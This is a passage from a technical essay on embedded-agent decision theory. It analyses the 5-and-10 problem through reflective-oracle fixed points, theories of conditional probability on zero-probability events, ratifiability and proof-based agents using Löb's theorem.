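Let x be the probability that the agent takes the 10, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (E, 1/2). If x is strictly between 0 and 1, both samplers halt and return 1 with the probabilities that the CDT agent uses, 1 for C₁₀ and 0.5 for C₅. E then again returns 1 with probability 0.75, so x must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If x is 0, C₁₀ never halts, and if x is 1, C₅ never halts. In both cases E waits for a sampler that never halts, so E never halts either.

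| Probability x of taking the 10 | What E does | Permitted corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never halts | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Strictly between 0 and 1 | Returns 1 with probability 0.75 | 1 only |
| 1 | Never halts | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Both x = 0 and x = 1 are among their own permitted corrections, so the problem has exactly two fixed points.

We still need to show that a complete reflective oracle exists for each. If we set the oracle's answer to (E, 1/2) to 0, the stronger existence result of Fallenstein and colleagues guarantees an oracle that gives this answer and is reflective on every other query. Under that oracle the agent always takes the 5, so E never halts and the conditions don't constrain the answer to (E, 1/2). The oracle is therefore reflective on that query too. Setting the answer to 1 instead gives an oracle under which the agent always takes the 10.

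Several fixed points remain even under the stricter definition, in which all the answers about a program share a single crossover point. In the existence proof, we can fix eval at 0 for E and for every half-finished computation that E can reach. None of these computations halts, so the one-step rules only average zeros with zeros, and Kakutani's theorem still gives values for the remaining entries. This produces an oracle under which the agent takes the 5, while fixing the same entries at 1 produces one under which it takes the 10.

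In this construction the whole comparison fails if either sampler fails. A small change makes it possible to see which value the agent gives to the bill it never takes. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program which always halts can sample from the probabilities that the oracle fills in. Replace C₁₀ and C₅ in E by programs of this kind. At x = 0, the 5 has its correct value of 0.5 and the 10 has whatever value q the oracle has filled in, so

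P(E() = 1) = (q − 0.5 + 1) / 2

If q is 0.2, this is 0.35, and the oracle must answer 0. The agent takes the 5 because it values the 10 at 0.2, and the definition allows that value. Taking the 5 is consistent for every q up to 0.5. Taking the 10 is consistent whatever value the oracle gives the 5, since no value exceeds 1.

A fixed convention, such as requiring the oracle to answer 0 about any program that would run forever under some oracle, does not ensure that the agent takes the better action. The original comparison program E is such a program, so the oracle would always answer 0 and the agent would take the action labeled 0, whatever the payoffs. Here that means taking the 5, though it would mean taking the 10 if the labels were swapped.

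### What the graph looks like

The graph of the permitted corrections against x consists of a horizontal line at height 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, and a vertical line from height 0 to height 1 at each end. The two fixed points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the graph meets the diagonal on which the correction equals x.

For the CDT agent the graph is only the horizontal line. Its comparison program halts and favours the 10 at every x, including 0, so the only fixed point is at the top right corner.

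Unlike the vertical drop in the liar's graph, the posts aren't needed for a consistent answer to exist. If both posts are removed from the doorway, the remaining graph is still closed and still meets the diagonal at x = 1, so the 5-and-10 problem has a solution without the bad fixed point. The bad fixed point exists because the reflection conditions don't constrain the oracle at x = 0, even though they force the same answer at every x just above 0.

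### Comparing products instead of ratios

The sampler might seem to be at fault, since it turns a division by zero into a program that never stops. One can avoid dividing altogether. Let U be the event that the world program returns 1, with intermediate utilities represented by coin tosses, and let A and B be the events that the agent takes the 10 and the 5. If P(A) and P(B) are both positive, P(U | A) is greater than P(U | B) exactly when

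P(U and A) × P(B) > P(U and B) × P(A)

Both sides are defined whatever the probabilities are. The conditional oracle in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses a comparison of this form. It returns 1 if the left side is larger and 0 if the right side is larger, and it may return either if they are equal.

In the 5-and-10 problem, P(A) = x, P(B) = 1 − x, P(U and A) = x and P(U and B) = 0.5 × (1 − x). The comparison is therefore between

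x(1 − x) and 0.5 × x(1 − x)

The left side is larger for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the oracle must again choose the 10. At x = 0 and x = 1, both sides are zero whatever the bills are worth. Multiplying out therefore replaces the undefined expression with a tie, and the permitted corrections and the two fixed points are the same as before.

The method needs high precision when x is close to 0. At x = 0.001, the products are 0.000999 and 0.0004995. An exact oracle can tell these apart, as it can for any positive x, but a device with an error of 0.001 could not.

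### Which poor choices are self-confirming

Consider an agent with n actions that is certain it will take action a. Let v be the expected utility of a given that certainty. Each of the other actions has probability zero, and the decision procedure has to give it some value. Write L(b) for the lowest value that the procedure is allowed to give to action b. Then

a is self-confirming exactly when v ≥ L(b) for every other action b

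If every other action b has an allowed value no higher than v, the value of a, then a is best or tied for best when each of those actions gets its lowest allowed value. If every allowed value of some b is higher than v, the agent would switch away from a.

An ordinary reflective oracle can fill in any value from 0 to 1, so L(b) is 0 for every b. The condition therefore always holds, and every action is self-confirming, including the worst one. Suppose an agent may take one of a hundred bills, worth from 1 to 100 dollars, and utility is the amount divided by 100. There are a hundred fixed points. In the worst, the agent takes the 1 dollar bill because it values each of the others at 0.01 or less.

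At a fixed point, the agent can randomise only among actions of equal value, because it can correctly evaluate every action it sometimes takes. For example, an agent choosing between two identical 10 dollar bills could mix between them in any proportion.

### How much freedom the missing value should have

Based on the criterion, raising L(b) might remove bad fixed points. An obvious first step is to rule out values that the action cannot produce. An agent that knows what the bills are worth has no reason to value the 10 at 0.2, because taking it does not produce a utility of 0.2 in any state of the world.

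If an action b has probability zero, its lower bound is the smallest utility u(b, s) over all states s, and its upper bound is the largest. If an action has positive probability, both bounds equal its conditional expected utility. An action is an acceptable choice if its upper bound is at least the lower bound of every alternative.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the payoff depends only on the action, so the lower and upper bounds for taking the 10 are both 1, even if the agent is certain that it will take the 5. Taking the 5 pays only 0.5, so it is no longer acceptable, and only the good fixed point remains. The same is true of the hundred bills and of any other problem in which the payoff depends only on the action.

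This rule uses information that the agent's probabilities don't contain. Its bounds come from a table u(b, s) that lists what each action would yield in each state. The sampler has only the outputs of the world program, which include utility, and no run in which the agent takes the 10. The textbook formula for EDT also contains a table of payoffs. If there is only one state, its probability given any action has to be 1, so the formula gives the 10 a value of 1. The 5-and-10 problem thus arises only if the agent has to learn the payoffs from its beliefs about the whole world, as an agent inside a world program does.

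The bounds help much less once the payoff depends on anything besides the action. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 10 is counterfeit and worth nothing, whatever the agent does. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 values it at 0.99. For an agent certain to take the 5, the probability that the 10 is counterfeit given that it takes the 10 is again 0/0, so the agent can assign it any value, even though it knows the unconditional probability is 1%. The bounds for the 10 are therefore 0 and 1, and taking the 5 is again self-confirming.

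In general, this rule permits an action if no alternative is guaranteed to do better. Every self-confirming choice is therefore worth at least as much as the best payoff the agent could guarantee with a fixed action. In the example with the possibly counterfeit bill, that guaranteed payoff is only 0.5, from taking the 5.

A stricter rule allows only values that are limits of the conditional value as the action's probability shrinks to zero. If the agent takes the 10 with a small probability x, then with the counterfeit risk the conditional value is 0.99 at every positive x. The limit is therefore 0.99, and the agent can't justify taking the 5.

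| Values allowed for the 10 when its probability is zero | Ordinary bills | 1% risk of a counterfeit 10 | When taking the 5 is self-confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any utility on the scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | In both problems |
| Any utility compatible with taking the 10 | 1 | 0 to 1 | Only with the counterfeit risk |
| The limit as x shrinks to zero | 1 | 0.99 | In neither problem |

The last row assumes that nearby beliefs vary only the agent's choice and that the world program otherwise runs as before. If any joint distribution over choices and bills is allowed, one can give probability ε to taking a counterfeit 10 and ε² to taking a genuine one. As ε shrinks, the probability that the 10 is counterfeit, given that the agent takes it, approaches 1, and the value of the 10 approaches 0. Limits of arbitrary distributions therefore allow everything that the bounds allow.

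Newcomb's problem shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program once before the agent chooses, and let x now be the probability that the agent takes one box. An ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently, so if the agent randomises, the predictor's run is no evidence about the agent's choice. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more when x is strictly between 0 and 1, as it is under CDT, so the agent would take both boxes and x would be 0. At x = 0 and x = 1 the oracle is again unconstrained, so both are fixed points, and at x = 1 the agent receives the million.

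Here a rule based on limits would remove the *better* fixed point. As x approaches 1, the value of taking both boxes approaches 1,001,000, which is more than the 1,000,000 from taking one box. If one random draw settled the oracle's answers for both runs, the predictor would always be right. Taking one box would then be worth 1,000,000 and taking both would be worth 1,000 at every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule would remove the two-boxing fixed point. COEDT, which defines the missing conditionals by limits, uses a shared draw of this kind.

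### Why the bad fixed point is fragile

Taylor calls the fixed point at which the agent takes the 5 "extremely unstable". If the agent gives the 10 a probability of one in a million, C₁₀ needs a million runs on average, but it halts and returns the right value. The agent then takes the 10 with certainty. The good fixed point is stable under the same change, since an agent that gives the 5 a probability of one in a million still takes the 10.

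The fixed point where both friends go to the bad café survives small doubts. If each goes to the good café with probability 0.01, the good café is worth 0.01 to the other friend and the bad one 0.495, so both still prefer the bad one. The friends correctly believe that going to the good café alone is worse, whereas the agent with the 5 has a false or arbitrary belief about the option it rejects. Any positive probability of taking that option would correct the agent's error. Repairing the conditionals therefore can't be expected to remove every bad fixed point.

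The bad fixed point is fragile but still consistent, because reflectivity is a condition on one table of answers and doesn't depend on what would happen if those answers were slightly different. The agent also has no reason to move away from it, since conditioning on evidence can't raise a probability of zero. *Musings on Exploration* describes the same trap for agents in general, where arbitrarily bad guesses about an action can persist if the agent is certain not to take it.

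A rule that discarded every fixed point that a small change would disturb would also discard the liar's only fixed point. The liar's only consistent answer is a fair coin, and an oracle slightly below one half would need to move all the way to 1. The liar's fixed point lies strictly between 0 and 1, whereas the bad fixed point of the 5-and-10 problem lies at the edge. Every point of the doorway's graph with x strictly between 0 and 1 is at height 1, so no sequence of such points approaches the foot of the left-hand post.

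### When a small positive probability is not enough

In the 5-and-10 problem, assigning an action any positive probability gives it the right conditional value, because the agent knows the world program and is uncertain only about its own output. An agent that is also uncertain about the world can assign every action positive probability and still get the conditional values badly wrong.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies an evidential agent whose beliefs come from a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction, a weighted average over all programs that favors shorter ones. These beliefs give positive probability to every finite history of actions and observations, so the agent never divides by zero, even if it reads its own source code. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning pushes the probability of some action very close to zero.

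The old problem can return even when the action has positive probability. Suppose the agent chooses between the two bills every day and considers two hypotheses. The first, with probability 0.99, is that the bills are ordinary and it always takes the 5. The second, with probability 0.01, is that the 10 is worthless and it takes the 10 half the time. The probability that it takes the 10 today is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But all of that probability comes from the second hypothesis, so the conditional value of the 10 is 0 and the agent takes the 5. Each day that it does so, it gains evidence for the first hypothesis, which is true, and its predictions improve, but its conditional value for the 10 remains 0.

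Wyeth gives an example in which the agent is unsure about its own later choices. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, would much rather stay put than drown, and can swim very well. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent plans only one step ahead and treats what it will do in the water as uncertain. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.3, jumping has an expected value of 0.3, so it stays. It would swim if it jumped, but it never jumps and so never finds this out.

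Wyeth had hoped to show that such an agent does almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain of both the true environment and its own actual policy. An edit to the post marks the theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent's values for actions outside its policy were close enough to the truth, but they can be too low, because near-certainty about what the agent will do barely constrains what it expects from doing something else. Wyeth thinks a special choice of oracle might repair the result but doubts it is true as stated.

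### Asking whether a probability is exactly zero

One possible repair is to have the agent check, before comparing the bills, whether its probability of taking the 10 is exactly zero, and take the 10 if so. An agent certain to take the 5 would then take the 10, which is a contradiction, so the bad fixed point would disappear. Some proof-based agents use a rule of this kind.

With an oracle, the difficulty is getting a correct answer. Suppose a device Z could say, for any program, whether its probability of returning 1 is exactly zero. Then one could write

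L() = 1 if Z answers that P(L() = 1) is zero, and 0 otherwise

Let z be the probability that Z answers yes, which is also the probability that L returns 1. If z is above 0, the correct answer is no, so z should be 0. If z is 0, the correct answer is yes, so z should be 1. No value of z is therefore consistent. Randomizing at the threshold gave the earlier liar a consistent value, but here any randomness makes z positive, so yes is the wrong answer. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply because the graph isn't closed. The permitted correction is 0 for every positive z but 1 at z = 0.

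The nearest question you can ask a reflective oracle is whether the probability is above zero. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is positive, but may answer either way if it is exactly zero. This freedom gives a closed graph and lets the liar, M() = 1 − O(M, 0), have a consistent solution. In the only such solution, the oracle always answers 1 and M always returns 0, so the oracle answers that the probability is above zero when it is exactly zero, as the conditions allow.

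The same permission defeats the agent's check, so the bad fixed point, in which the agent always takes the 5, remains. Let T be a program that runs the agent and returns 1 if it takes the 10. The agent first queries (T, 0), takes the 10 if the answer is 0, and otherwise makes the comparison E. If the agent always takes the 5, the probability that T returns 1 is exactly zero, so the oracle may answer 1, and the agent proceeds to E. C₁₀ never halts, so the oracle may answer 0 to E, and the agent takes the 5.

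Asking whether C₁₀ halts would be no better, since C₁₀ halts exactly when the agent has a positive chance of taking the 10. A positive threshold does rule out x = 0, and is in effect a rule of forced exploration. If the agent takes the 10 whenever the oracle puts the probability of doing so below 0.01, then x = 0 forces the oracle to answer 0, so the agent takes the 10, which contradicts x = 0.

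## Giving a value to an act one is certain not to perform

A rule that makes the agent take the 10 whenever doing so looks too unlikely changes the agent's behaviour. Philosophers of probability have mostly tried to change the theory of conditional probability instead, so that an agent certain to take the 5 can still assign a value to taking the 10. Not everyone thinks this change is worthwhile. Fusco, for example, keeps the ratio formula and sets the zero case aside in a footnote.

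### Conditional probability without a ratio

*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) argues that the ratio formula, usually treated as the definition of conditional probability, is a theory of it, and a false one. People judged how likely one thing was given another long before anyone wrote the formula down, so the formula could fail to match the concept they were using. Hájek's main test is the probability of a possible event given itself, which he takes to be always 1. Suppose you roll a die and learn that it landed odd. "Even" now has probability zero, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 for the probability that the die landed even given that it landed even, though the answer is plainly 1.

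Hájek treats conditional probability as the basic notion and keeps the ratio as a constraint on it. If P(A and B) and P(B) have definite values and P(B) is above zero, the probability of A given B must equal P(A and B)/P(B). Otherwise, the ratio does not determine it. The unconditional probability of X is the probability of X given something necessarily true.

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi worked out axioms for this approach in the 1950s. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives a version that is essentially Rényi's. Let W be the set of all possible worlds, and let μ(V | U) be the probability of V given U, where U is any event the theory allows conditioning on.

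- Certainty: μ(U | U) = 1.
- Addition: μ(V₁ or V₂ | U) = μ(V₁ | U) + μ(V₂ | U) if V₁ and V₂ cannot both happen.
- Multiplication: μ(V | U) = μ(V | X) × μ(X | U) if V is contained in X and X is contained in U.

A function that satisfies these axioms gives a Rényi space, also called a conditional probability space. Popper functions meet further requirements on which events can be conditioned on. If U can be conditioned on, so can any event that contains U, and so can "U and V" whenever V has positive probability given U. U need not have positive probability given W. When it does, the multiplication axiom yields the ratio formula.

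Suppose that in the earlier example with two bills, there is a 1% chance that the 10 is counterfeit and worth nothing. The agent is certain that it will take the 5.

| World | Probability | Probability given that the agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5, the 10 is genuine | 0.99 | 0 |
| Takes the 5, the 10 is counterfeit | 0.01 | 0 |
| Takes the 10, the 10 is genuine | 0 | q |
| Takes the 10, the 10 is counterfeit | 0 | 1 − q |

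The value of taking the 10 is q. For the world in which the agent takes a genuine 10, the multiplication axiom reduces to 0 = q × 0, which is true for every q, so there is a Popper function for each q from 0 to 1. The axioms guarantee that taking the 10 has some value, but the agent can still take the 5 if q is at most 0.5.

The axioms do settle the case where the bill can't be counterfeit. If we delete the two counterfeit worlds, "takes the 10" and "takes the 10 and gets 1" become the same event, and the certainty axiom gives taking the 10 its correct value of 1. Primitive conditional probabilities therefore allow exactly the same values as the earlier rule, namely any utility compatible with the act.

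One could set q to 0.99 on the grounds that the agent thinks its choice has no bearing on whether the bill is counterfeit. Hájek finds judgements like this compelling. A fair coin lands heads with probability one half given almost anything, including events of probability zero. But the textbook definition of independence, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), cannot express the judgement here, because it reduces to 0 = 0.01 × 0 whatever q is. The agent has to assume separately that the bill is as likely to be counterfeit given that it takes the 10 as given that it takes the 5. That assumption fixes q, but it is an extra belief about an act the agent never performs. In Newcomb's problem, the same assumption, that the contents of the box are independent of the choice, would settle the question in favour of two-boxing.

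A more basic doubt is whether anybody needs these numbers. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, rejects Hájek's examples in which the condition has already been ruled out. If I know that a coin landed heads, I will never update on its having landed tails, and Easwaran adds that outcomes conditional on acts that weren't done are irrelevant to decision theory. I think this is right about past acts. But the agent in the 5-and-10 problem rules out taking the 10 *before* choosing, and its choice depends on the number that Easwaran would leave undefined. He himself says that decision theory needs probabilities conditional on every possible act.

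Easwaran also suggests treating acts as backgrounds against which an agent has probabilities, instead of as events that have probabilities. The agent would then have one distribution for taking the 5 and another for taking the 10, without dividing by the probability of either act. This is natural enough for a human modeller, but a world program that contains the agent produces only the distribution for the act the agent actually performs, so the other distribution must come from elsewhere.

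### Ranked and infinitesimal probabilities

Another approach keeps unconditional probabilities but allows degrees of near-impossibility. In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed lexicographic probability systems, which replace a single distribution with an ordered list μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, …. Halpern explains the list as a series of hypotheses. The agent relies on μ₀ until it observes something that μ₀ gives probability zero, then switches to the next hypothesis that allows the observation. To condition on an event, one deletes every distribution that gives it probability zero and conditions the rest in the usual way. The agent compares options by expected utility under the first remaining distribution and uses later ones only to break ties.

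In the example of the bills, let μ₀ assign probability 1 to the agent taking the 5. Let μ₁ assign probability 1 to the agent taking the 10 and probability r to the 10 being genuine. Conditioning on taking the 10 eliminates μ₀ and leaves μ₁, so the 10 is worth r. The modeller chooses r when specifying μ₁, so this value is the same free number as before.

A list can contain more information than a Popper function. In an example of Halpern's, μ₀ gives two states equal probability and μ₁ gives the first probability 1. A bet on the first state is then better than a bet on the second with the same prize. Any increase in the second bet's prize reverses this, and no Popper function represents these preferences.

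The extra detail in these lists can be unwelcome. Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, imagines that Apple is certain no competitor will develop a foldable phone, but has definite beliefs about what would follow if Samsung or Huawei did. One list ranks a Samsung phone as less remote than a Huawei phone and another ranks them the other way, yet both lists produce the same conditional beliefs. Siniscalchi therefore counts one plan as strictly better than another only if it is better under every list that produces those beliefs.

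This caution doesn't help an EDT agent with the bills. Such an agent conditions on one act at a time, so it never needs to rank the acts it won't perform. Siniscalchi's lists also all share the conditional beliefs that the agent lacks. If we extended the requirement to every possible r, the agent could not rank the bills when there is a risk of a counterfeit, because the 5 is better if r is below 0.5 and the 10 is better if r is above it.

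One can also give the 10 an infinitesimal probability ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. The ratio formula then works again. If the agent takes a genuine 10 with probability rε and a counterfeit one with probability (1 − r)ε, the value of taking the 10 is

rε / ε = r

The size of ε cancels, but r is still free, and Halpern's results explain why. When there are finitely many possible worlds, lists and infinitesimal probabilities represent the same preferences between options with real-valued payoffs. Lists whose distributions don't overlap also match the conditional probability spaces that allow conditioning on every non-empty event. With infinitely many worlds these equivalences can fail, and infinitesimal probabilities are then the most general of the three. For a choice between two bills, though, changing the formalism does not determine the missing value.

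Hájek's objection to infinitesimals seems weak here. He complains that nobody can say which infinitesimal they mean, since the usual constructions rely on the axiom of choice and there are many number systems to choose from. But Halpern describes a small number system, made by adding a single ε to the real numbers, that is enough for two bills, and ε drops out of the answer anyway.

Hájek's more damaging objection is that conditioning brings back the zero probabilities that infinitesimals are supposed to avoid. An agent that conditions on what it learns gives that probability 1 and gives everything incompatible with it exactly 0. Suppose the agent starts with an infinitesimal probability ε of taking the 10, then reads its own source code and works out that it takes the 5. Conditioning on this discovery reduces ε to 0, so conditioning on taking the 10 again gives 0/0. Hájek adds, jokingly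 but with some force, that an omniscient God would be irrational if rationality required giving every possible event a positive probability.

### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Probability theory can't avoid conditions of probability zero, even when no agent is predicting itself. At most n incompatible events can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive real probability. Almost every line of longitude therefore has probability zero of containing a point chosen at random on a globe. If we condition on such a line by taking a limit, as seems natural, the answer can depend on which limit we take.

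If a point chosen uniformly at random on a sphere lies on a given great circle through the poles, how likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

- Draw a band of constant width around the circle and let the width shrink to zero. In the limit, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. Of the 180 degrees from pole to pole, 60 lie within 30 degrees of the equator, so the answer is 1/3.
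- Take all points whose longitude is within a small angle of the circle's, and let the angle shrink. This region is a pair of wedges, wide at the equator and narrowing to a point at each pole. Half of each wedge's area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, because sin 30° = 1/2, so the answer is 1/2.

In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, the same great circle gets different conditional distributions depending on which shrinking regions are used to approach it. Hájek makes a similar point with strips around the equator that are wider in the west than in the east. As these strips shrink, the limit gives the western hemisphere a probability above one half. Anyone who relies on limits needs a reason to exclude such strips that doesn't already assume the answer is one half.

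Andrey Kolmogorov responded by conditioning on the result of an experiment, such as a measurement of longitude, rather than on an event alone. The conditional probabilities given the same circle can then differ depending on the experiment. Rescorla, in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, compares this to Gottlob Frege's puzzle about a person who believes something of the morning star but not of the evening star, though both are Venus. On this view, what an agent should believe given the circle can depend on how the agent represents it.

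The geographer can take limits over bands or wedges of positive probability around the circle, but the agent with the bills cannot do the same, because taking the 10 has no neighbouring acts. Hájek likewise points out that such limits are no help with a die already known to have landed odd. Kolmogorov's theory requires only that the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions, reproduce the unconditional ones. For taking the 10, this requirement is again 0 = q × 0, which holds for any q.

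One can vary the agent's *beliefs*, but with the counterfeit risk, the limiting value of the 10 again depends on which nearby beliefs one allows. One must make the same choice when taking limits of fully mixed distributions, which give every possibility positive probability and appear in both conditional oracles and games.

### Should a deliberating agent predict itself?

All these repairs accept that the agent has a probability of taking the 10 and that this probability may be zero. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought it was a mistake to assign such a probability at all. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that a theory of rational choice should disallow probabilities for the options an agent is choosing between. In 2003 Hájek used this view to argue against the ratio formula, since an EDT agent would then have no probability to put in the denominator.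 He later changed his mind, and in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* he examines the arguments for the ban and rejects them all.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines an argument about betting. Suppose having a probability means being willing to bet at certain odds. Someone is about to take the $10 bill, and you offer him a ticket that pays only if he takes the $5 bill. He gains by accepting the ticket and switching to the $5 bill only if the ticket earns him more than the $5 he would give up.

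| Price of ticket | Prize | Price as a share of prize | Total if he buys it and takes the $5 bill | Does he buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 | 0.14 | $11 | Yes |
| $1 | $5 | 0.20 | $9 | No |
| $100 | $106 | 0.94 | $11 | Yes |

The man buys tickets at rates of 0.14 and 0.94 but not at 0.20, so no betting rate describes him. Hájek replies that bets are a poor measure of belief whenever the bet affects the thing it is about. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him awake. This seems to me a good answer. The tickets change what the man will do, but he could still have had a view about it beforehand.

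Spohn also argued that an agent does not need probabilities for its own acts. It needs to know only what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result. Hájek points out that EDT, in the form its founder Richard Jeffrey gave it, does use these probabilities, as the denominators in its conditional probabilities. The example of the two bills partly supports each claim. The bills are worth 1 and 0.5 for every probability of taking the 10 strictly between 0 and 1, so the exact probability makes no difference within that range, as Spohn thought. But at zero, the probabilities conditional on taking the 10 are undefined because their denominator is zero.

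Levi's best-known argument starts by supposing that a rational agent assigns probabilities to its own options. Levi holds that such an agent must be certain it will choose rationally, so it is certain it will not choose any option that its principles of choice rule out. But for Levi, an option is available only if the agent regards choosing it as a serious possibility. The available options are then exactly the acceptable ones, and the principles of choice cannot rule out any of them.

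Hájek disputes nearly every step of Levi's argument. A rational agent may doubt its own rationality, and may even be required to. An agent that is certain of choosing rationally may still be working out which choice that is. And a diner who is certain to order the red wine is still *able* to order the white. The agent stuck on the 5 illustrates Levi's worry, since it ranks the 5 first only because it regards no other bill as possible. Hájek's distinction explains the error, since the agent is able to take the 10 and ought to evaluate it, but the distinction doesn't determine what value the agent should give the 10.

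If Spohn and Levi are right, the bad fixed point can't arise during deliberation, because the agent has no belief about its choice that the choice could confirm. It would value each bill from conditional probabilities that it holds independently, and take the 10 if those are correct. But the ban on probabilities for one's own choices also rules out probabilities for anything one knows will happen if and only if one makes a particular choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent gets the higher payoff if and only if it takes the 10, so it would have no probability for its own payoff.

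A program with a reflective oracle can't easily obey the ban on assigning probabilities to its own acts. The oracle answers every query, including queries about the agent's own output, so the agent would have to be built never to use those answers. Huw Price, who defends a version of Levi's view, has similarly suggested that people may have probabilities for their own acts while deliberating, but that these are disconnected from the choice. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to the "transparency" of first-person reflection on one's mental states. An EDT agent that followed Price's suggestion couldn't divide by those probabilities, so it would again need another source for its conditional values.

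James Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek allow an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, so they do not solve the 5-and-10 problem. Joyce argues that an agent has better evidence than any onlooker about what it will do, because its own intention is evidence. The stuck agent has excellent evidence of this sort, since it is certain that it will take the 5, and it does. Hájek would have EDT use primitive conditional probabilities, which replaces the undefined ratio with the free number q.

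Letting agents assign probabilities to their own acts does make one useful tool available, Brian Skyrms's deliberational dynamics, which Hájek cites in favour of such probabilities. The agent begins undecided, works out the expected utility of each option, moves probability towards those above its current average, and repeats. If it starts with a probability of one half for each bill, its average is 0.75. The 10 is worth 1, so its probability rises towards certainty. The method leads to the 10 from every starting point except certainty of taking the 5. There the average is 0.5 and the 10 has no defined value, so the agent's probabilities never change.

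### Ratifiability

Jeffrey had his own reason for wanting to amend EDT, which was that it recommends one box in Newcomb's problem. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he separated deciding on an act from performing it. An act is ratifiable if it is the best act to perform, conditional on having decided on it. Write V(B | decide A) for the expected utility of performing B after deciding on A:

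V(B | decide A) = Σ P(S | decide A and do B) × u(B, S)

An act A is ratifiable when V(A | decide A) is at least V(B | decide A) for every alternative B. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor predicts decisions with 99% accuracy, and performing the act gives no further evidence about the prediction.

| Decision | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
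| Take both boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in each row. Therefore only the decision to take both passes the test, and the amended EDT agrees with CDT.

The ratifiability test needs the value of taking both boxes after deciding on one. For an agent that always does what it decides, that combination has probability zero, even while the agent is undecided. If such an agent gives probability one half to taking each bill, EDT defines a value for both acts. But its probability of deciding on the 5 and taking the 10 is zero, so it can't tell whether the 5 is ratifiable. The amendment therefore introduces an undefined ratio in a case where plain EDT had none.

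Jeffrey answered that a person can decide on one act and perform another. People are sometimes interrupted, or their hands slip, so this has a positive probability, however small. The answer works with ordinary bills. An agent who had decided on the 5 would get 1 by slipping and taking the 10, while an agent who had decided on the 10 would get only 0.5 by slipping and taking the 5, so only the 10 is ratifiable.

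The trouble is that a slip can itself be evidence. Suppose the counterfeit 10 is printed on sticky paper. An agent that has decided on the 5 picks up the other bill by accident with probability 0.02 if it is counterfeit and 0.0001 if it is genuine. Given such a slip, the probability that the 10 is counterfeit is

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

The 10 is then worth about 0.33, so deciding on the 5 is ratifiable. The agent has correctly valued taking the 10 by accident, but it can't infer from this what the 10 would be worth if it took it deliberately.

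Bas van Fraassen raised the corresponding objection to Jeffrey's treatment of Newcomb-like problems. If the predictor foresees the act actually performed, including any slip, then an agent that decides on one box but accidentally takes both will probably find the opaque box empty. Whichever the agent decides, taking both boxes is then worth 11,000 and taking one is worth 990,000. One-boxing becomes the only ratifiable act, so the amended theory gives the answer Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

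The causal version of the test, the self-ratification to which Fallenstein and colleagues compared their reflection conditions, needs no slips. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. To test the 5, the agent updates P(K) only on the decision it has actually made. Hypotheses on which the 10 pays 1 keep their weight, so the 5 fails. But this borrows the causal way of valuing the alternative, which EDT was meant to do without.

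It is also odd to assume that a program can slip. Its output is its act, so nothing can cause a slip between them unless a designer adds randomness. In that case, the agent does take each bill some of the time.

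## Keeping every action possible: proof-based rules and random exploration

If a designer adds randomness, the agent never has to divide by zero when it conditions on an action. Researchers working on proof-based agents found a rule that has a similar effect without randomness. Under this rule, the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. With either method, the agent can never be certain that it won't take a particular action.

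### Agents that search for proofs

Let A be the agent's program and U the world program, and count payoffs in dollars, so that U() = 5 if A() = 5 and U() = 10 if A() = 10. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and their outputs. For each action a, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form

A() = a → U() = u

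and treats u as the value of a. The arrow is the implication of ordinary logic, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true, and so is "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000". With probabilities, an action the agent is certain to avoid has no value. With proofs, an action that PA refutes has every value at once, and the agent uses whichever one it finds first.

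This can cause problems even though PA can also prove the correct values from the code of U. Löb's theorem gives the agent a non-obvious way to refute an action before it has chosen.

Write □P for "PA proves P". Everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, so one might expect PA to prove □P → P for every P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that PA does this only in the trivial case where it already proves P:

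If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). Gödel's method of building self-referring sentences supplies one.

1. Suppose □L. Then PA proves L, so it proves □L → P. PA can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves □L, and therefore P. This argument works inside PA, which thus proves □L → □P.
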